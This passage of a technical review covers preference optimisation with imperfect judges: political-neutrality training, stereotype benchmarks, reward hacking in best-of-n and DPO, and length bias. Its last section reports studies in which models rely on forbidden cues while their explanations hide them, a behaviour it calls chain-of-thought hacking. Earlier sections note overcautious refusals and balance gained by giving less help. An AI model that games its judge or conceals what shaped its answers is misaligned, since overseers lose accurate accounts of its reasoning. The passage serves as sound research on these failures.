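1. The prompt asks the model to "tell me about" a controversial topic.
2. In advance, Gemini 3.1 Pro has written two accounts of that topic, one with a covert left-wing slant and one with a covert right-wing slant.
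3. A judge places the model's answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between the two accounts, where 3 is the midpoint, and separately rates its helpfulness.
4. The reward is the product of a balance score and a helpfulness score.

| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the midpoint and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| At the midpoint but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
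| Strongly slanted and helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken or useless | 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores keeps the reward for bland answers low. Despite the method's name, the reward pushes each answer separately towards a target and never compares answers to opposing requests. Consistency follows if the targets for both sides are equally fair.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the training judge and GPT-5.5 as the evaluator:

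| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model beat every other model tested, including much stronger ones. It also had the highest average of the two scores when scored by each of three other judges, although its Sentiment Consistency ranged from 45.2% to 61.5% depending on the judge.

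Some of this advantage probably comes from training on material similar to the test. One training prompt has the form "Tell me how good X is", and two of the five test templates use almost the same wording. The training and test judges also used the same list of manipulation techniques, so changing the judge doesn't test whether the list is a good one. Phan and colleagues used no human labels of covert bias.

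A test that Anthropic released in 2025 provides better evidence because its requests differ substantially from the training prompts. It measures whether a model helps both sides of a dispute comparably. Training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 82% to 98%, compared with 90% for GPT-5.5 and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The training therefore seems to have taught the model to help both sides more equally, but there is weaker evidence that it also made the model's language fairer.

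The judge scores new answers throughout training, and the size of each score matters as well as the order, unlike in DPO on a fixed set of pairs. But Phan and colleagues didn't train a DPO model with the same judge, so their results don't show that reinforcement learning is necessary. A developer could test whether it is by training a model with DPO on pairs built from answers scored with the same product.

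### What developers have published

Several AI developers have published aims, tests or instructions on political neutrality. OpenAI's evaluation grades single answers for the five forms of bias described earlier. According to Panchagnula and colleagues' summary of the results, an OpenAI model stayed neutral on neutral and slightly slanted prompts but became more biased as the prompts grew more emotionally charged, which agrees with what they saw in smaller models. Phan and colleagues point out that this evaluation doesn't compare how helpful a model is to each side. OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave also includes goals for neutrality.

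Meta was more explicit about the direction of bias, saying in a statement quoted by Hagendorff that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated topics. Its goal was for its Llama models to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Hagendorff also cites efforts by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to present its Grok models as an "anti-woke" alternative. Grok 4.3 scored 53% on Anthropic's test of equal help, the lowest of the models that Phan and colleagues tried, so presenting a model this way is not evidence that it is even-handed.

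Anthropic has published that test and the instructions on even-handedness that it adds to conversations on its website. Phan and colleagues found that these instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's Sentiment Consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its Helpfulness Consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%. Many answers went from fully helpful to partly helpful, so the model seems to have become more balanced largely by giving less help. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a user's request for a one-sided argument should count.

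The experiments on open models are more useful for judging the methods than comparisons between commercial models, even though the open models are smaller. Commercial models differ in far more than their training against bias, so comparing them can't show what preference training contributed to a finished model. A specification, a test or a set of instructions doesn't show that either.

### What should neutral mean?

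These experiments reward different behaviour as neutral. Phan and colleagues want models to treat comparable requests equally. Panchagnula and colleagues use a reasoning prompt to ask for balanced coverage of the arguments for and against a policy. Hagendorff puts accuracy first and would accept a political lean that results from it.

Balanced coverage, accuracy and equal treatment can conflict, for example when a chatbot answers a question about a spending bill. Suppose the bill's opponents rely on a cost estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten. Balanced coverage would include the estimate, because it is their main argument. Accuracy requires the chatbot to say that the estimate is wrong. Equal treatment allows the correction, as long as the chatbot would correct the bill's supporters just as readily. But if one side makes more errors, the answer will contain more corrections of that side,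 and a judge looking for unequal scepticism may count this as bias.

A test of equal treatment also depends on which subjects it compares. Obama and Reagan were both two-term presidents, so comparing answers about them seems reasonable. Phan and colleagues also pair empathy with logic and systemic racism with rugged individualism. An honest answer could treat the members of those pairs differently, for example because systemic racism is an alleged social problem and rugged individualism is an ideal. A judge that scores answers for symmetry would still penalise the difference.

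Their training signal has a similar problem, because the midpoint between two slanted accounts isn't necessarily true or fair. If Gemini's left-wing accounts are milder than its right-wing ones, the midpoint will be too far to the right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model would inherit any such asymmetry, so they checked the quality of the accounts. They say the method should affect only what the two sides dispute and leave consensus positions unchanged. This is plausible for many political topics, but the two sides often disagree about which positions are consensus.

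Hagendorff objects to making models politically neutral. He argues that real neutrality would mean moral relativism or indifference to harm, and that efforts to remove a left-wing lean give equal weight to views that spread misinformation or exclude people. He also notes that developers' guidelines emphasise harm and fairness but not authority, loyalty or sanctity, which matter more in conservative moral thinking.

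That last point weakens his case. If developers chose to encode some moral values and leave out others, then part of the lean comes from that choice rather than honesty. A conservative could accept all of Hagendorff's evidence about guidelines and still conclude that the guidelines are biased.

Phan and colleagues' method changed which policies Qwen3-14B preferred. They had the model choose between pairs of US policy proposals and placed it on a scale built from simulated preferences of politicians, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Training moved the model from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the centre but still on the Democratic side. They don't claim that the centre is correct, and suggest that developers could instead aim for the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates before recommending policy.

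Summaries of one side's views avoid much of this dispute, because they are judged against what the authors argued. The dispute matters most when a model answers in its own voice or has to divide space fairly between the sides.

### Stereotypes about social groups

Tests of social bias often include the correct answers, so developers can make preference pairs without a judge. One widely used test, BBQ, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine characteristics, including age, gender, disability and race. In one question, a couple are choosing between two preschools, one with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good preschool teacher.

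Half of the questions are ambiguous. If the text gives no more information about the teachers, the correct answer is "not answerable", and naming the woman would follow a stereotype. The other half provide enough evidence to choose. If the text also includes evidence that the man has more experience and the woman has many bad reviews, the correct answer is the man, and refusing to choose is incorrect.

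Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used DPO to train three models on 3,847 of the gender questions. They turned each question into two pairs, with the correct answer as the chosen text and each of the wrong answers as a rejected one. They then tested the models on held-out gender questions and on all the questions about other characteristics. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

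| Model | All questions | Ambiguous | Enough evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | +14.5 | +2.8 | +26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +7.6 | +3.7 | +11.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.7 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

Overall accuracy rose for every characteristic in all three models, although training covered only gender. Most of the improvement came from questions that gave enough evidence to answer. Before training, the models usually did worse on these than on the ambiguous ones, which Paraschou and colleagues attribute to excessive caution about sensitive subjects. Training therefore did at least as much to make the models answer when they should as to stop them from guessing.

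Some of Mistral's gain came from following the answer format better, which is unrelated to bias. It often didn't give the single-letter answer the instructions required, and training raised its share of valid answers by about 5 to 11 points for most characteristics. The Qwen averages are slightly inconsistent. Each characteristic has equal numbers of the two kinds of question, so the overall change should be about 4.2 points, not 3.7.

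On ambiguous questions, some losses don't show in the averages. Accuracy on physical appearance fell in all three models, and chance is very unlikely to explain the drops (p < 0.001 in each). Llama's accuracy also fell significantly on sexual orientation and disability. The disability result is less certain (p < 0.05), because testing so many combinations of model and characteristic will produce a few results at that level by chance.

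Paraschou and colleagues call this bias spillover. It can't come from a judge's mistakes, since the pairs came from an answer key. One possible cause is that a quarter of the pairs taught the models to prefer a named person to "not answerable", and the models may have applied this preference to unfamiliar characteristics where the evidence was missing. Lower accuracy on ambiguous questions shows that a model guessed more often, but not whether its guesses followed the stereotype.

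Paraschou and colleagues describe an earlier study that reported more straightforward success. In it, Wei, Abdullah and Huang (2025) had a model write morally ambiguous stories with male and female characters, and then neutral judgements of them. Fine-tuning and DPO on this material reduced gender bias on BBQ. Such a result doesn't rule out spillover, because a study that measures only the targeted bias can't detect harm to other groups.

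*BiasGRPO* (2026) credits Allam (2024) with showing that identity preference optimisation (IPO) was the most effective variant of DPO for reducing bias. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected texts, instead of an ever wider one, and penalises gaps that are too small or too large. This should help when the pairs are few or repetitive, because the model is less likely to overfit to them. *BiasGRPO* itself uses reinforcement learning that compares several answers with each other. It argues that the separate model used to estimate rewards in an older method can be unreliable on subjects as nuanced as bias.

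A second common test, StereoSet, also checks whether reducing bias damages a model's language. As *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) explains, each item offers three ways to complete a sentence. For one item they are "soft", which fits a stereotype, "determined", which goes against it, and "fish", which makes no sense. A fair model should prefer the stereotype about 50% of the time. The combined score, which runs from 0 to 100, is

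language score × (the smaller of the stereotype rate and 100 − that rate) ÷ 50

where the language score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful word to the unrelated one. In one of the paper's results, a model with a method called Self-Debiasing had a language score of 92 but preferred the stereotype 78% of the time. Its combined score was therefore only about 41. On Llama 3.1, the existing methods in the comparison mostly failed to reduce bias, and in some areas they increased it.

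Reducing one bias can worsen others and make text less coherent. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), cited by Paraschou and colleagues, found this in some cases when they used StereoSet to test methods for reducing gender or racial bias. Best-of-n sampling does not train the model, so it avoids side effects from training, but a judge that favours stereotyped answers would make the system return more of them.

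Spillover can also be beneficial. After Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on political topics, they estimated how it valued the lives of different groups by asking it to choose between outcomes. Before training, it valued white people's lives above those of every other racial group, typically by a factor of about 38. Training reduced the factor to about 3. The estimated values also became more equal across religions and political orientations. Forced choices may not predict how a model treats people in ordinary use, but the change is large, and none of the training prompts required the model to compare lives.

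## When does optimising a judge's score lower the real quality?

Choosing texts by a judge's score lowers their real quality when the texts with the very highest scores are worse than those slightly further down the ranking. Adding candidates in best-of-n sampling then improves the output at first, but makes it worse after the first few. DPO can do the same if it trains a model too hard on the judge's rankings. The theory applies to anything a judge measures imperfectly, including faithfulness and political balance. But the experiments in this section measured general quality or factual accuracy, not faithfulness to a source or political or social bias.

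### The winner's curse

In best-of-n sampling, a text can get the top score because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so a disproportionate number of winners are overrated. Khalaf and colleagues relate this to what economists call the winner's curse. When bidders in an auction each estimate what an item is worth, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it and so pays too much.

Suppose nine summaries are equally good, and the judge's scores contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest score will be about 0.74 points too high on average.

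This doesn't by itself make the output worse. If the nine summaries differ in true quality with the same standard deviation as the judge's errors, the winner's score will be about 1.05 points above average, and half of that lead will be real. With more candidates, the developer would overestimate the chosen summaries by more, but the summaries would still get better.

Quality falls only if the highest-scoring texts are worse, on average, than texts with slightly lower scores. This can happen if the judge occasionally makes very large errors, which put more or less random texts at the top of the ranking. It can also happen if the judge rewards a trait that is good only in moderation. For example, some confidence may make a summary clearer, but the highest scores could go to summaries that drop every qualification the author made.

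### A worked example

Let u be a text's rank by proxy score among the model's own outputs, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Suppose its true quality is

2u − 1.5u¹⁰

For most of the ranking, the second term is tiny and quality rises with the score. Quality peaks at 1.44 for texts at about the 80th percentile, then falls to 0.5 for the top-scoring text.

With n candidates, the winner's u averages n/(n + 1) and its u¹⁰ averages n/(n + 10). The average true quality is therefore

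2n/(n + 1) − 1.5n/(n + 10)

| Candidates (n) | Winner's average rank | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

True quality is highest with four candidates. From 24 candidates onwards it is slightly lower than with no selection, although the proxy score keeps rising.

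Given two random texts from the model, this judge would rank them correctly about 88% of the time, a higher pairwise accuracy than any metric achieved in Ri and colleagues' tests. But all its mistakes involve texts in the top fifth of the ranking. That fifth makes up 20% of the outputs without selection and 87% when the judge selects from nine candidates. Accuracy on random pairs is therefore a poor guide to how many candidates are safe.

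### Four possible curves

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the strength of optimisation beyond which true quality falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence continue to rise. In the example, it is n = 4. They also state a theorem about the shape of the curve, which rests on three main assumptions:

1. The judge gives every text a different score, so that each text has a definite rank.
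2. Increasing n always favours higher-scoring texts. For any two texts, the higher-scoring one becomes more likely relative to the other.
3. True quality has an upper and a lower limit.

Best-of-n meets the second assumption because its density at rank u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Moving from four candidates to eight multiplies the density by 2u⁴, a factor that is larger for higher-scoring texts.

The theorem's conclusion is that average true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. That leaves four curves:

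| Name | What happens to true quality as n grows |
| --- | --- |
| Monotonic improvement | It rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | It rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | It falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | It falls throughout |

Khalaf and colleagues call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows for a judge that improves the output at every n.

The theorem is also too strong as stated, because limits on true quality don't guarantee that average quality changes direction only once as n increases. Adding 2u¹⁰⁰⁰ to the quality formula in the example makes a tiny group of the highest-scoring texts excellent. Average quality then rises to 1.18 at n = 4, falls to 0.79 around n = 75 and passes 1.5 by n = 1,000. The conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, as in the original example. A developer who sees quality fall after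 a few candidates therefore can't be certain that it will keep falling, but can't count on an undiscovered group of excellent texts to raise it again.

### Finding the threshold

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, estimates the threshold from a set of texts that have both proxy scores and trusted measurements of true quality:

1. Replace each proxy score with its rank, from 0 to 1.
2. For a given n, use the texts to estimate how average true quality would change if n were slightly larger.
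3. Search for the n at which that change is zero.
4. Round to the nearest whole number.

In the example, the change is zero when 2/(n + 1)² equals 15/(n + 10)². The solution is n ≈ 4.18, which rounds to 4.

The trusted measurements are needed only once, but collecting them is the hard part. An expensive judge could supply them, though the most trustworthy source for judging faithfulness would be people who compare each summary with its article. The measurements must also include enough top-ranked texts, because with 24 candidates, 71% of winners come from the top 5% of texts. If annotators had checked 200 summaries, only ten would be in that group, and the estimate would depend mostly on those ten.

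HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n and a new method called Best-of-Poisson. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. At any given average rank, its KL divergence is at most about 0.007 nats above the lowest possible. It therefore comes very close to the exponential weights that are the ideal solution of RLHF and DPO. It has only one setting to tune, μ, while soft best-of-n has two, n and λ. But Best-of-Poisson doesn't correct a faulty judge. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose and then fell with it, as it did with ordinary best-of-n.

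Their second experiment used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, to stand in for true quality. They trained small reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's preferences. In half of the training sets, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Each small model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where true quality rose and then fell, choosing the right n or μ stopped optimisation at the peak, so tuning worked for these methods as well as for soft best-of-n.

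The experiment shows that a small judge can lead best-of-n to pick worse answers even when nobody has planted a fault in the judge. But AlpacaRM measures general quality and has faults of its own, so people might not see a decline at the same n. Trying several values of n on the same trusted data would also find a good n, so the main lesson is that collecting such data matters more than the formula.

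A threshold that is right on average may be wrong for a particular prompt. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that it may be impossible to know in practice where overoptimisation begins, especially for an individual prompt.

### Is best-of-n the best way to use an imperfect judge?

Two theoretical papers seem to disagree about how well best-of-n can perform. Huang and colleagues prove that it can do worse than another method using the same judge, even with the ideal number of candidates, n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be, up to a logarithmic factor.

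Huang and colleagues measure success by average true quality. They compare the output with that of a better model and ask how large the shortfall could be. Let ε be the judge's typical error on ordinary samples, more precisely the square root of its mean squared error. Let C measure coverage, meaning how well the model's own samples cover the texts that the better model would write. If C is large, the good texts are rare among the samples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall for best-of-n is at most

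C/n + ε√n

As n grows, the first term falls because the pool is more likely to contain a good text, but the second rises because the pool is also more likely to contain a text that the judge badly overrates. At the best n, the total is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas no method can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than in proportion to ε. For ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.05. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n cannot improve on the ε^(2/3) rate in some cases.

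Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, or how often the selected text is truly better than a fresh sample from the model. They also measure the judge's error differently, as the share of random pairs it puts in the wrong order. They argue that this fits practice better, because developers usually train and test reward models on pairwise comparisons. It also fits best-of-n better, because doubling all the judge's scores changes its squared error but not which text is selected.

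Both results can hold because exceptional texts barely raise the win rate. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, nearly all of a model's answers are between 40 and 50, and one answer in 200 reaches 100. Always returning an answer of quality 50 gives a win rate of over 99% but an average quality of only 50. Returning the exceptional answer instead adds less than one percentage point to the win rate but 50 points to average quality. A developer who cares about win rate can therefore stop at a small n, before the judge's rare mistakes matter much, while one who cares about average quality has to keep sampling and will encounter those mistakes.

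Whether win rate is a good measure of summary quality depends on the kind of error. If a summary is simply faithful or unfaithful, win rate rises with the share of faithful summaries. For example, if selection raises that share from 30% to 65%, the selected summaries have a win rate of 67.5% against unselected ones, with ties counting half. Huang and colleagues also find best-of-n close to optimal for answers that are either right or wrong. But if some errors are much worse than others, win rate is a poor measure, because a summary that reverses an author's position and one that omits a side remark might each count as one loss.

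Best-of-n is "optimal" in Sriraman and Block's theorem only in the sense that no other method has a much better worst-case guarantee. The theorem doesn't show that best-of-n works well with an ordinary judge. In the guarantee, the harm from the judge's mistakes grows in proportion to n times the share of pairs it orders wrongly. The judge in the worked example gets about 12% of pairs wrong, so with nine candidates this product is more than 1. A win rate can't fall by more than 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the loss. Real judges of summaries are often less accurate than the one in the example.

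### Two corrections

In ordinary best-of-n, increasing n, the number of candidates, produces better texts, but it also means the judge's mistakes can distort the output more. Each paper proposes a method that separates these two effects, so that a developer can generate more candidates without trusting the judge more.

Huang and colleagues' method is called InferenceTimePessimism. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in a text's probability more heavily:

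1. Draw a pool of candidates and score them.
2. Choose β, which sets how cautious the method should be.
3. Find the cutoff at which the weights, each equal to (score − cutoff)/β or zero if that is negative, average 1 across the pool.
4. Draw further candidates and accept each one with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Return the first candidate accepted. If none is, return one last ordinary sample.

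If three equally likely texts score 5, 4 and 2, setting β = 1 gives a cutoff of 3 and weights of 2, 1 and 0. The method then returns the first text two thirds of the time, the second one third of the time and the third never. With β = 1/3, the cutoff rises to 4 and the method always returns the first text.

The weights grow linearly with the score, not exponentially, so β limits how much more likely any text can become, however large the pool. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β, this method achieves the best possible rate for average quality. Beyond a certain pool size, enlarging the pool further does not weaken the method's guarantee.

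They tested it on mathematics and science questions, using Phi-3-Mini, a small model, to write the answers. The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over a single sample, first for best-of-n with 8,192 candidates and then for their method with the same maximum:

| Judge | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH (competition problems) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
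| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 → 0.9 | −5.6 → −0.7 | 3.3 → 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 → 5.6 | 7.6 → 14.3 | 15.4 → 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 → 12.0 | 25.4 → 24.5 | 41.7 → 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 → 12.4 | 16.2 → 21.1 | 21.7 → 26.7 |

With the smallest judge, best-of-n made answers to school mathematics problems less accurate than they were without selection. The correction removed that loss and did better than best-of-n in eight of the twelve comparisons. But many of the differences are within the margin of error, and the comparison favours the correction because Huang and colleagues used the best β for it but kept best-of-n at 8,192 candidates, far more than most developers would use. According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better in these experiments, or did as well with fewer samples.

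Sriraman and Block's own correction is much simpler. It draws N candidates, keeps the highest-scoring 1/M of them, and returns one of those at random. With nine candidates and M = 3, it returns each of the top three with equal probability.

In the worked example, that gives an average quality of 1.21, compared with 1.09 for returning the top text. With 300 candidates, a random choice from the top 100 gives about 1.26, while the top text alone gives 0.54. The harm from the judge's mistakes now depends on M, not on the number of candidates. A bad choice of M still lowers quality. With M = 9, quality settles at about 1.00 as the number of candidates grows, which is worse than ordinary best-of-nine.

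This method uses only the order of the scores, so it works the same way whether the judge's scale is coarse or fine, as long as it breaks ties at random. Sriraman and Block prove that it matches the best possible guarantee for win rate, and that Huang and colleagues' method can do far worse on that measure. They report no experiments and expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where developers don't need performance to hold up as n grows.

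Other remedies have had mixed success. Khalaf and colleagues list several, including combining multiple reward models and adding further penalties. Jinnai and colleagues' hybrid of best-of-n and minimum Bayes risk decoding is another.

### Overoptimisation in DPO

DPO can overoptimise too, because its KL penalty limits how far a model moves but not which direction it moves in. Suppose a developer treats the judge's ranking in the worked example as the reward and trains the model until it reaches DPO's ideal solution. A text at rank u then becomes more likely in proportion to e^(u/β), and the average true quality is:

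| β | Average true quality |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 0.025 | 0.75 |

A smaller β lets the trained model move further from the reference model, so it has much the same effect as a larger n. Real training rarely reaches the ideal solution, so the number of passes through the data also matters.

Researchers have known since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) that quality typically falls as optimisation increases. Khalaf and colleagues based their AlpacaRM experiment on that paper's design, in which one reward model stands in for true quality and trains the others. Huang and colleagues cite the paper and found the same fall in quality with newer models. They also cite their own earlier proof that a KL penalty can miss the best possible guarantee whatever the value of β. Their remedy for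 training, χPO, uses the chi-squared penalty instead.

Quality fell in two of the DPO experiments described earlier, for different reasons. In Pipano and colleagues' test on Reddit summaries, repeated passes through the data worsened DPO's results but not SquaredPO's, so the decline probably came from likelihood displacement rather than errors in the preference labels.

The second round of Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization is a clearer case of reward hacking, because it raised consistency, which the proxy rewarded, but lowered factual precision. This result is more relevant to work on unfaithfulness, though it concerns factuality and comes from a single small model.

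### Longer answers and more formatting

The most familiar side effect of training on a judge's preferences is longer text. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured this effect for three reward models in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they had a reward model score five responses and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They then trained Gemma-2-9B, an open chat model, on the pairs with one pass of DPO.

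Before training, the model's answers to the MT-Bench questions averaged 1,323 characters. The average rose to 1,538 after training with the smallest judge, GRM, and to 1,612 after training with a larger one, FsfairX. (The paper once calls these figures tokens, but it defines length in characters, which is also more plausible for answers of this kind.) The number of bold-text markers per answer rose from 15 to between 19 and 21.

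Shinoda and colleagues tried two simple corrections for length and one of their own. A length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the score for each character, and another method estimates the effect of length statistically and removes it. Their own method, CIRM, works inside the reward model:

1. Run the reward model on 500 examples and record the activity of each neuron, the basic unit of the network.
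2. Find the neurons whose activity is most closely correlated with each of five features: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text.
3. Record each of those neurons' median activity.
4. When scoring new texts, hold those neurons at their medians, so that differences in these features have less effect on the score.

The method alters 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% of those in FsfairX. The table compares it with the length penalty. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The adjusted win rate corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's tendency to favour long answers.

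| Judge that ranked the training texts | Length | Win rate | Adjusted win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (no DPO) | 1,323 | 40.2% | 48.4% |
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 1,538 | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| GRM with length penalty | 1,194 | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| GRM with CIRM | 1,511 | 56.6% | 59.2% |
| FsfairX, 7 billion | 1,612 | 58.6% | 55.3% |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 1,346 | 54.6% | 61.0% |
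| FsfairX with CIRM | 1,611 | 60.5% | 57.8% |
| INF, 70 billion | 1,669 | 61.5% | 59.0% |

DPO made the answers better as well as longer, so the extra length isn't reward hacking in the strict sense. But the extra length does exaggerate the improvement. With FsfairX, the win rate rose by 18 percentage points and the adjusted win rate by only 7.

A bigger judge didn't solve the problem. INF led to the longest answers, although it preferred the longer text in only about 51% of the pairs that differed in length. A developer therefore can't predict how long a model's answers will become from how often the judge prefers the longer text.

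CIRM hardly changed the length of answers. It removed 27 of the 215 characters that training with GRM had added, and two of the 289 added with FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues see this as a strength, because the length penalty with GRM made answers shorter than the untrained model's and lowered the ordinary win rate. But the length penalty gave a higher adjusted win rate than CIRM with both judges. CIRM may improve a reward model in general, but these results are weak evidence that it removes a preference for length.

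The features CIRM targets can affect accuracy as well as style. In one of the paper's examples, FsfairX scored a long, heavily formatted explanation of autumn leaves that included a made-up "autumn hormone" slightly higher than a short, correct one. With CIRM, the correct explanation scored higher. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, CIRM raised scores by 0.3 to 1.0 points in three of four combinations of model and judge, and lowered the fourth by 0.3. These changes are too small to show that removing a judge's bias toward formatting makes a model more truthful.

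## Can a judge's preferences make a model hide what influenced its answer?

A judge that reads only the finished text can penalise a model for admitting that it used forbidden information, but not for using it without saying so. If the information leads to answers that the judge prefers, a response that uses it silently will outscore one that admits it. Ferreira and colleagues found that both best-of-n sampling and DPO can make small models rely more on a forbidden cue without a matching rise in how often their explanations mention it.

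Selection and training favour explanations that leave out the cue that influenced the model's answer. This has been called chain-of-thought (CoT) hacking. It is a form of reward hacking and doesn't require any intention to deceive.

### Two tasks with a forbidden cue

In the mathematics task, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" with three problems and worked solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to solve. The prompt ends with an instruction not to use the solutions.

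In the pronoun task, the model chooses between a male and a female pronoun in sentences like the earlier one about the toolmaker. The prompt tells it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. The sentence doesn't reveal anyone's gender and the model can't decline to choose, so a model that doesn't rely on stereotypes should pick the stereotyped pronoun about half the time.

Ferreira and colleagues ran each request again without the cue to find out whether it affected the answers. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, and the profession with a neutral word such as "person". In one problem, the model had to work out how long a man needs to take five tablets at 15-minute intervals. Without the solution, the model multiplied five by 15 and answered 75 minutes. With the solution, it gave the correct answer of 60 minutes and explained that the man takes the first tablet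 at 0 minutes. The same point appears in the solution, but the model didn't mention having seen it.

In a pronoun example, the model chose "him" for a "person" who thanks a customer and "her" for a "file clerk" who does the same. It explained that "her" was the most neutral option.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the responses, and two Skywork reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, judged them. A larger Llama model then labelled whether each explanation acknowledged the cue. On samples of 100 responses, its labels matched human labels 95% of the time for mathematics but only 79% for pronouns, where it tended to find stereotypes that weren't there.

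Ferreira and colleagues also tested the larger reward model on prepared responses to 200 of the mathematics problems. When the prompt prohibited using the solutions, correct answers that acknowledged using them scored lower than those that didn't. Without this rule, both kinds scored highly. The reward model therefore applied the instruction reasonably, given that it had access only to the text.

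### Choosing the best of 16

The table shows the results when the larger reward model chose from 16 responses. "Cued answers" are correct answers in the mathematics task and stereotyped ones in the pronoun task.

| Task and prompt | Cued answers, 1 sample → best of 16 | Acknowledgements, 1 sample → best of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, with solution | 75.2% → 93.6% | 2.7% → 1.7% |
| Mathematics, without solution | 56.4% → 78.6% | 0.1% → 0.0% |
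| Pronouns, with profession | 56.7% → 72.4% | 23.3% → 30.3% |
| Pronouns, without profession | 49.1% → 51.5% | 9.8% → 8.1% |

The pronoun results are the stronger evidence. Selection hardly changed the answers when the prompt omitted the profession, but it made stereotyped answers much more common when the prompt included it. The gap between the two prompts grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points. Acknowledgements also became more common, but by a smaller amount.

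The mathematics results are weaker than they look. Accuracy rose more without the solution than with it, so the gap between the two shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. Most of the rise from 75.2% to 93.6% therefore probably came from the reward model's ability to recognise correct answers, which is what a developer would want. The fall in acknowledgements amounts to two or three of the 254 test problems and could be chance. With a smaller writer, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gap did widen, from 11.8 to 17.5 points.

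Ferreira and colleagues also counted an individual response as unfaithful if it gave the cued answer without acknowledging the cue and the model answered differently when the cue was missing. This count rose steadily with the number of candidates. But they compared each selected response with a randomly drawn response to the prompt without the cue. Selection makes the selected response more likely to be correct and doesn't affect the random one, so the count would rise even if the reward model only picked correct answers.

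### After DPO

The DPO comparison is fairer because the same trained model answers both versions of the prompt. The table shows the percentage-point difference in how often the model gives the cued answer with and without the cue. "Majority" means that Ferreira and colleagues sampled 16 responses and counted an item as correct or stereotyped if most of the responses were.

| Task and decoding | Untrained | DPO, 8-billion judge | DPO, 27-billion judge |
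| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, greedy | 18.1 | 22.8 | 23.9 |
| Mathematics, majority | 26.4 | 33.6 | 33.3 |
| Pronouns, greedy | 4.8 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| Pronouns, majority | 10.5 | 8.0 | 20.9 |

The gap widened in seven of the eight comparisons. In those seven, the corresponding gap in acknowledgements grew by less or shrank.

For the 8-billion-parameter writer, however, DPO mainly increased the use of the solution and did not make the model less open about it. Before DPO, the model already concealed nearly all of its reliance, with a gap of 18.1 points in accuracy and 1.6 in acknowledgements under greedy decoding. After DPO with the larger judge, the gaps were 23.9 and 4.3 points, so the acknowledgement gap grew proportionally more than the accuracy gap.

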